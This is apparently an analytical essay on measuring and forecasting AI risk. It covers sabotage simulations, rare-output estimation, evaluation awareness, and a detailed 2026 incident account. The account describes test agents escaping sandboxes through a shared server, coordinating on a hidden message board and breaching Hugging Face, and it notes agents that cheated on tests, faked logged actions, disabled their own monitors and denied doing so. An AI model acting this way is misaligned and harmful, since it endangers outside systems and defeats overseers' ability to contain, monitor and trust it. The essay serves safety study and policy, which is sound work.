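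The July incident makes it harder to dismiss the attacks on the grounds that Astra may have known nothing was real. The model involved, Mythos 5, referred to its real targets as "personas", and AISI's leading explanation is that it took them to be simulated. If a model will attack people it considers imaginary, the safety of real people depends on its ability to recognize that they are real.

In another set of simulations, UK AISI gives models a job at an AI company and checks whether they try to sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models and found no confirmed sabotage. In later tests, UK AISI gave some models a work history that already contained reasoning about sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match what it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared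 with 5–8% for two earlier Anthropic models. So finding no sabotage in one simulation doesn't rule out bad behaviour when the situation begins differently.

Tests of what a model can do are easier to interpret than tests of what it is inclined to do. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs of AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while Sol never succeeded. A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models more initial access. Completing the task still shows that a model can do it under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test, but a model that fails might lack the ability or might be holding back.

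### Forecasting the worst response

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. Even if every tested prompt produces a safe answer, a rare one might not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the risk from the rarest prompts using only a small sample. Their method has five steps:

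1. Collect a sample of prompts like those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to it will show the bad behaviour. If 3 answers out of 500 are bad, the estimate is 0.6%.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
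5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The line in step 4 has the equation

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where a and b are the numbers that fit the sample best. The reason for using a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, which produces approximately this line.

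In practice, the line means that whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, or 10^(−6), and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, or 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will keep doing so:

| Number of prompts | Worst prompt's chance of a bad answer |
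|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6), or 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^(−4), or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, and compared the forecasts with the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer.

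Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models, this fell to 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the other 28% of forecasts must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

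The researchers also studied power-seeking and attempts to avoid being shut down. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions assigning a model different jobs and personalities, and gave it multiple-choice questions with one misaligned answer. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were wrong by an average of 0.05. A developer would most need a forecast when no instructions in the sample had made the model favour the misaligned answer. In those cases the average error rose to 0.14, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

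Small risks add up over many prompts, as they do over many critical tries. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used samples of 1,000 prompts.

The largest simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the samples. Using 1,000 prompts to predict what happens over a billion would mean extrapolating to a million times the sample size. The researchers expect this to work, but nobody can easily check it. The method also assumes that real prompts come from the same source as the sample, but attackers change their approach when one fails.

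The forecast could fail completely for a model like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Such a model might be dangerous on every prompt that contains its trigger and safe on all others. If the sample didn't contain the trigger, the results would form a smooth line with no sign of the danger, just as a count of small reactor faults gives no warning of a hydrogen explosion.

### Probabilities too small to sample

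Step 2 of the method requires an estimate of each prompt's risk, but simple sampling can't measure very small risks. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no examples. The estimate is then zero whether the true probability is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20). They studied a simple version of the problem, in which the behaviour is the model choosing a particular next token (a word or part of a word).

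One solution is importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampling answers from that version, and correcting for how much more likely it is than the original to give them. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Researchers count each appearance as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. In a thousand samples, the answer appears about 100 times, which counts as 0.001 occurrences, or one in a million per sample. Researchers would need millions of samples from the original model to get a similar result.

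*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to the random variation in a model's responses to a fixed prompt. The method samples responses from an unsafe version of the model, then corrects for the difference between how likely each response is from that version and from the real model. The correction works well only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the real one. If the real model has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never shows, the estimate of how often the real model fails will usually be too low. The search for harmful responses may also reveal how the model could fail, which could help developers fix it.

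*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if a tenth of all cases reach the first of six increasingly bad stages, and a tenth of the cases at each stage reach the next, then one case in a million reaches the last. Researchers can estimate each fraction from a modest sample. The calculation resembles an event tree, but the researchers measure every step on the model itself. They still have to choose the behaviour in advance, so none of these methods can estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has thought of.

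### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, weakens all these experiments if it changes how the model behaves. Jones and colleagues' method requires test prompts that resemble real ones, but if a model can recognise a test, the test prompts differ from real ones in some way it can detect.

Models' awareness of being tested has already affected safety assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

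In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the effect holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate its cheating nearly fivefold.

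Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings. They compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test cases and in 5–24% of the real ones.

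This is apparently because models often misunderstood what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen matched the tests with real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. But together with peralice's result, their study suggests that testers can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to every measured risk.

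Measuring awareness is also difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models distinguish tests from real use. Changing the model that produced the examples of real use could change which models seemed most aware. A question that measured awareness well in one model could do little better than chance on another, so a low score may mean that the question was unsuitable for that model.

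Researchers have tried to correct for a model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity during the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment in which this made a model's answers more like those it would give in use. However, the intervention may also change something else. When Sheshadri's team used a similar technique to make models more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

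Developers can also make tests more realistic, but newer models may detect tests that earlier ones did not. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can detect even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. OpenAI therefore also observes models during training and real use, and gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Observing real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but reveals a failure only after it has happened.

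### What could carry over to a more dangerous system

The optimistic case is strongest where one failure has helped researchers find another. AISI studied an incident involving an Anthropic model, and its simulations then revealed similar behaviour in an OpenAI model before its public release. AISI believes it could greatly expand this approach. Models also still misbehave in many tests they recognise as tests, so such tests can still reveal misbehaviour. Christiano's hope that developers can learn enough from gradual progress depends on results like these.

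A sceptic can object that these methods mostly find problems people already know to look for. Researchers planted the flaws in the model organisms, based the simulations on past events and chose which rare behaviours to forecast. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. A model able to cause a catastrophe would probably be better than today's models at recognising tests, and might have a reason to behave well in them.

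Findings about what can happen are the most likely to carry over to stronger models. If a flaw can survive safety training in a weak model, there is little reason to think one couldn't in a stronger model. Measured rates are less likely to carry over, because they change with the model, the instructions and how the model interprets the test. Results that show no failure deserve the least trust, because they are reassuring only if the testers looked for the right failure and the model didn't hide it. In September 2026 OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

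Researchers could test part of this dispute by publishing forecasts from their experiments before a model's release and comparing them with what the model then does. Hsu and Arnesen made this kind of comparison for warnings, but after the fact. If the forecasts proved accurate for several generations of models, the optimists would have a much stronger case. But the comparison would work only for failures common enough to appear in ordinary use, and it could not include a real opportunity for a model to take control from people.

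## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 read as precursors

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Seven months later, AI agents it was testing broke into another company. The attack was real, and investigators have since published unusually detailed accounts of it, so it is the best case so far for analysing an AI incident the way the NRC analyses a reactor precursor.

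### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could exploit flaws in software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct internet access, but they could still reach a shared server that supplied approved software.

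The trouble had started in May, during training. An agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the server to reach the internet. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. Staff took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

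The next day agents built a new message board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its dataset servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July. By then agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

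METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents were stuck on tasks that had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

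The agents had quickly worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. California's later lawsuit against OpenAI alleges incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. It also alleges unauthorised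 access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested these allegations.

### Which safeguards failed and which held

A reactor analyst would start with the initiating event. Here it was the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, in a test with many unsolvable tasks. The analyst would then go through the safeguards that stood between this event and serious harm:

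| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separation of agents from one another | Failed, through the shared server |
| Block on internet access | Failed, through the shared server |
| Filters and automatic reviews used in OpenAI's products | Not in use during the test |
| Response to early warnings | Closed some routes, but the tests resumed |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Raised no effective alarm until 19 July |
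| Hugging Face's defences | Let agents in, then cut them off on 13 July |
| Ability to shut the agents down | Held |
| Records of the agents' actions | Mostly held |

The first two safeguards failed through the same component, a common-cause failure like a flood that disables both emergency generators.

OpenAI had product safeguards, but they were not in place during the test. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, and that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results suggest that customers faced a much lower risk, but they are OpenAI's own, and developers will keep testing models without those safeguards.

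OpenAI's failure to act on warnings resembles what happened after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse, when the warning at Babcock & Wilcox was lost between departments and companies. OpenAI's warning was lost inside one company in under six weeks. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. The leaders who handled the server's failure on 5 July did not understand the significance of the message board.

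OpenAI managed to shut the agents down, but not all at once. It blocked the test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

The records were good enough for investigators to reconstruct most of the attack. But METR found faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them apparently small trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, a question that matters because investigators of a worse incident would depend on these records.

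Chance also seems to have helped limit the attack. Around the start of 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by that morning all the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR doesn't know why they stopped. The attack slowed sharply afterwards, so an analyst shouldn't credit Hugging Face's defences alone.

### Why nobody can give the incident a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack came nowhere near this. For it to have done so, at least three more things would have had to go wrong:

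- The agents would have had to pursue a much more harmful aim, or be willing to do far more damage for the sake of a test score.
- They would have had to reach systems on which many lives or very large sums depend, such as a power grid.
- They would have had to do the damage before anyone stopped them, or keep running on computers that OpenAI could not shut down.

The NRC would multiply the chances of the remaining steps, but nobody has failure records for these three, and the result varies widely depending on the guesses used. If each step has a 1% chance, the result is one in a million, which would barely make the attack a precursor by the NRC's standard. If each has a 30% chance, the result is 2.7%, or 27 times the threshold for a significant precursor. The steps also aren't independent, which could raise the 2.7% to as much as 30%.

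More investigation could narrow the range. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish after such an incident, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out that question and the question of how effective the safeguards were. METR's investigators also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away.

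They did learn a lot about the early steps. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. This measures the rate of one step under one set of conditions. A reactor analyst could reuse such a rate for years, but OpenAI has withdrawn the model that produced most of this data.

### Four readings of the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and adds that it might be the last. On this reading, dangerous behaviour appeared while people could still stop and study it. Investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI also traced part of the behaviour to training. A run that contributed to the research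 model had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with systems outside their task, and the agents did so more often as training went on. This is the kind of lesson Christiano hoped developers would learn before the first critical try. But OpenAI searched for this cause after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sees the attack as the predictable result of a company putting growth ahead of safety. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar complaint from 15 states, that the model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight. The missed warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted on the day OpenAI published its findings, support both criticisms. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit that every major AI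 laboratory has identified the same challenge. That may be true, but OpenAI and other companies can all have weak safeguards at once.

Others see the episode as closer to an ordinary security failure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) quotes one of his engineers, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, classes the episode among "accidental cyberattacks". OpenAI also leans this way in its technical report, describing the attack as an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

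The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks people have already lost control of AI in significant ways. In the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he points out that the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing, and warns that similar events could easily happen in financial markets.

These readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different claims. An AI that sought power and an AI that only wanted to pass its test could both have broken into Hugging Face, so the attack does little to show whether future systems will try to take over. It does refute the smaller claim that OpenAI's sandbox would contain its own agents, a claim whose decisive outcome people survived and could learn from.

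Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and carried on, which the "ordinary security failure" reading does not easily explain. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. A better sandbox would have contained that agent without changing what it was inclined to do. This may be why the researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

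The attack is also slight evidence about whether a hostile AI would wait until it was sure of winning. These agents didn't wait. They tried things that failed, got in each other's way and described their plans openly. But they were hiding from an automatic scoring program, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. We can therefore infer little from their carelessness about how a model would act if it were trying to deceive people.

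### What changed afterwards

Precursors are useful only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI did. It restricted access to the research model, delayed large training runs, tightened its sandboxes and spent more on automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning. The company said in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

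Containment failed again on 20 September, despite the new defences. According to California's complaint, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, whereas in July the agents had been online for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. But the response was still slow, because nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before people intervened.

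OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is the strongest evidence that precursors can lead companies to make sacrifices, because OpenAI gave up a planned product before it had harmed any customer.

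In October, two OpenAI agents interfered with their own monitoring. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes an agent that was told not to send messages on a workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't know whether the models were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. If they tend to evade it, the company can't assume that monitoring and good behaviour will fail independently.

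In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that lets METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. The major AI companies also signed an agreement on responsible development at the White House, but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that it isn't binding.

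Barkett and colleagues proposed a test for the normalisation of deviance. Under that test, OpenAI's pauses in August and September look like learning, because they followed safety news. Its decision to resume tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, looks more like normalisation. Five months at one company is too little evidence to settle the question, particularly as OpenAI was facing regulators and lawsuits by the end of that period.

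### Counting incidents

It is tempting to plot these incidents on a graph and ask whether AI is getting more dangerous. The record can't support that yet.

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies. OpenAI published six incidents in September under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers the next batch, which included two that OpenAI rated "critical" but didn't discover or disclose until months after they happened. By the time California sued in November, OpenAI had made 27 incidents public. The state says OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. These figures suggest that the public had seen about a third of the cases, though the cases were not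 necessarily all successful attacks.

Outsiders have found some incidents first. OpenAI promised its disclosure policy after independent researchers revealed that its agents had been active on a German wiki. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*, the company conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Targets can also report incidents, as Epoch AI did in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. It describes three events in October in which agents from another organisation's safety test probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff, without reaching private data.

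Outside reports could help estimate how many incidents a company misses. Suppose a company lists 80 incidents, and outsiders searching independently find ten, eight of which are on the list. The company then seems to catch about 80% of incidents, so the true total would be around 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimated total would be too low if the company and the outsiders mostly find the same conspicuous cases.

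Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without a count of the agent runs in which they could have occurred. Eighty incidents would be one in 12,500 if there were a million runs, but about one in a million if there were a hundred million. Outsiders rarely learn such totals, though METR's account of July is a partial exception. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments and about 1,200 joined the message board, so no more than about 6% did. Without similar figures from others, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's list is longer than Anthropic's because its agents misbehave more often, because it runs more of them, or because it searches harder for incidents.

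The categories also keep changing. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that standard, many of the 80 cases might not count, since OpenAI could presumably stop most of the agents once it noticed. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. This is a near miss in the strict sense, and people counting incidents could disagree about whether to include it.

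Quieter failures may never be recorded. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most important failures often look like normal work, and that organisations get used to them before recognising the danger. The paper offers a framework but doesn't estimate how common such failures are. Still, a break-in that crashes servers is much easier to notice than a company's slow loss of the ability to check its AI systems' output.

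### What developers have to report

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems that collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. The main rules for AI concentrate on harm that has already happened:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, rights or critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only as background to a serious incident |
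| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, loss of control or stolen models that cause injury or death, and some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Only the deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely follows California | 72 hours | Largely follows California |
| OECD definitions | Nothing, since they create no legal duty | None | Yes, as "hazards" |

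The attack on Hugging Face probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, which OpenAI has signed. But the German wiki incident fits neither of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes.

California's AI law, SB 53, counts loss of control only if it injures or kills someone. Nobody was hurt in July, and KQED reported that the law didn't cover the incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Astra agent came close to this when it removed its monitor and then denied doing so. But the developer is the first to judge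 whether the risk has grown enough, and OpenAI says it can't yet explain what happened.

The OECD separates "incidents", in which AI has led to harm, from "hazards", in which it plausibly could. Hazards include both near misses and predictions, so a count of hazards mixes the two. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classes OpenAI's warning of December 2025 as a hazard, although no agent had done anything. An AI system also writes the explanations for these labels, so the classification may contain errors.

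American nuclear plants must report certain faults even when no one is harmed. A similar rule for AI could require a report whenever an agent leaves its sandbox, uses a password nobody gave it, or disables a monitor. That rule would have required OpenAI to report the internet access of 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

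## Expert forecasts and safety cases

Nobody has failure records for the steps between the attack on Hugging Face and a catastrophe, so any figure for them has to come from judgement. Researchers can ask subject experts or skilled forecasters for a number. Alternatively, a developer can write out its whole argument that a system is safe, so that others can check it for mistakes.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

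Weather forecasters improve partly because they find out the next day whether it rained. Forecasting contests reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a penalty of

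q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q, and exaggerating in either direction makes it larger.

If the event is human extinction, the first half of the left-hand side disappears, because nobody would be left to work out the score or collect a prize. Only (1 − q)p² remains, and it is smallest when p is zero. Forecasters who cared only about the prize would therefore report zero risk, whatever they believed.

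A catastrophe with survivors avoids this problem, but low probabilities are still hard to tell apart. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 0.01%, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. If 1% is correct, there is still a 60% chance of no catastrophe in 50 years, and the forecaster who was wrong would then have the better score. An insurer could settle a similar disagreement about house fires in one year by checking thousands of houses. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

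### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to collect such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war with "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events accurately, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, joined mixed teams and finally considered other teams' arguments. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

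The two groups gave these median probabilities for events by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Each side had a reason to distrust the other. People who worry about extinction are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the specialists may have been unusually pessimistic before they entered the field. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and most knew much less about AI. These forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT.

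By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute hoped to learn whether people who forecast well in the short term gave different estimates of long-term risk. It found no clear link. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament's two groups were also about equally accurate overall, so their records don't show which group's estimate of extinction risk to trust.

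Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. That result favours the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. A superforecaster could accept that AI is improving faster than expected and still think people will keep control of it.

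### Scoring forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters when no outcome is available. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into independent groups and pay each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If that group is careful and well informed, forecasters can best predict its median by giving their own best estimates of the truth.

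Their model describes how satisfied a forecaster will be with a forecast f:

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts and C(e) is the cost of effort e. The number α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The organisers can't reward closeness to θ because they don't know it, but they can measure closeness to f̄. A larger prize makes more research worthwhile. The model assumes that each person's information is unbiased. If everyone relied on the same misleading source, f̄ would move away from θ, and the prize would encourage people to repeat their shared mistake.

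Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. The participants answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers told one group that the five most accurate people would receive $100 each, another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the winners would be drawn at random.

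On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored against reality, −0.52 for people scored against the panel, and −0.34 for people with no incentive to be accurate. On a second measure, which also used participants' estimates of their own uncertainty, people scored against reality did better than those scored against the panel (−0.61 versus −0.51), and the difference was probably not due to chance.

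This is good evidence that the method encourages effort, but the test had an advantage that a forecast of extinction lacks. The superforecasters on the panel expected the organisers to score them against what happened, so the participants were predicting the answers of people who were trying to predict real events. When the subject is extinction, neither the panel nor the participants expect to be scored against the outcome.

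Forecasters can also agree without doing any research. Suppose they are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and the prize goes to people who give the same answer. They could win by all saying zero, all repeating a figure of 100 million from a quick web search, or all doing serious research and arriving at 500 million. Karger and colleagues show that if everybody knows that at least one participant will do the research and that careful researchers would all reach the same answer, only careful answers remain stable. But the second condition failed in the 2022 tournament, where informed people studied the same question for months and gave very different answers. A superforecaster could have correctly predicted that the AI specialists would say 3% and still thought them wrong.

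### Questions that would move both sides

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the dispute. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' estimates implied that answering one of the top questions would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

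An invented example helps to explain why such questions are hard to find:

| | Chance that the test finds the ability | Estimate of risk if it does | Estimate of risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Sceptical forecaster | 10% | 0.75% | 0.05% |

Both forecasters are consistent, because averaging over the two possible test results gives their present estimates of 20% and 0.12%. If the test finds the ability, both estimates rise, the sceptic's about sixfold, and the gap between them widens from about 20 percentage points to 24. If it doesn't find the ability, the gap narrows to about 12 points.

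### Whether governments should use these probabilities

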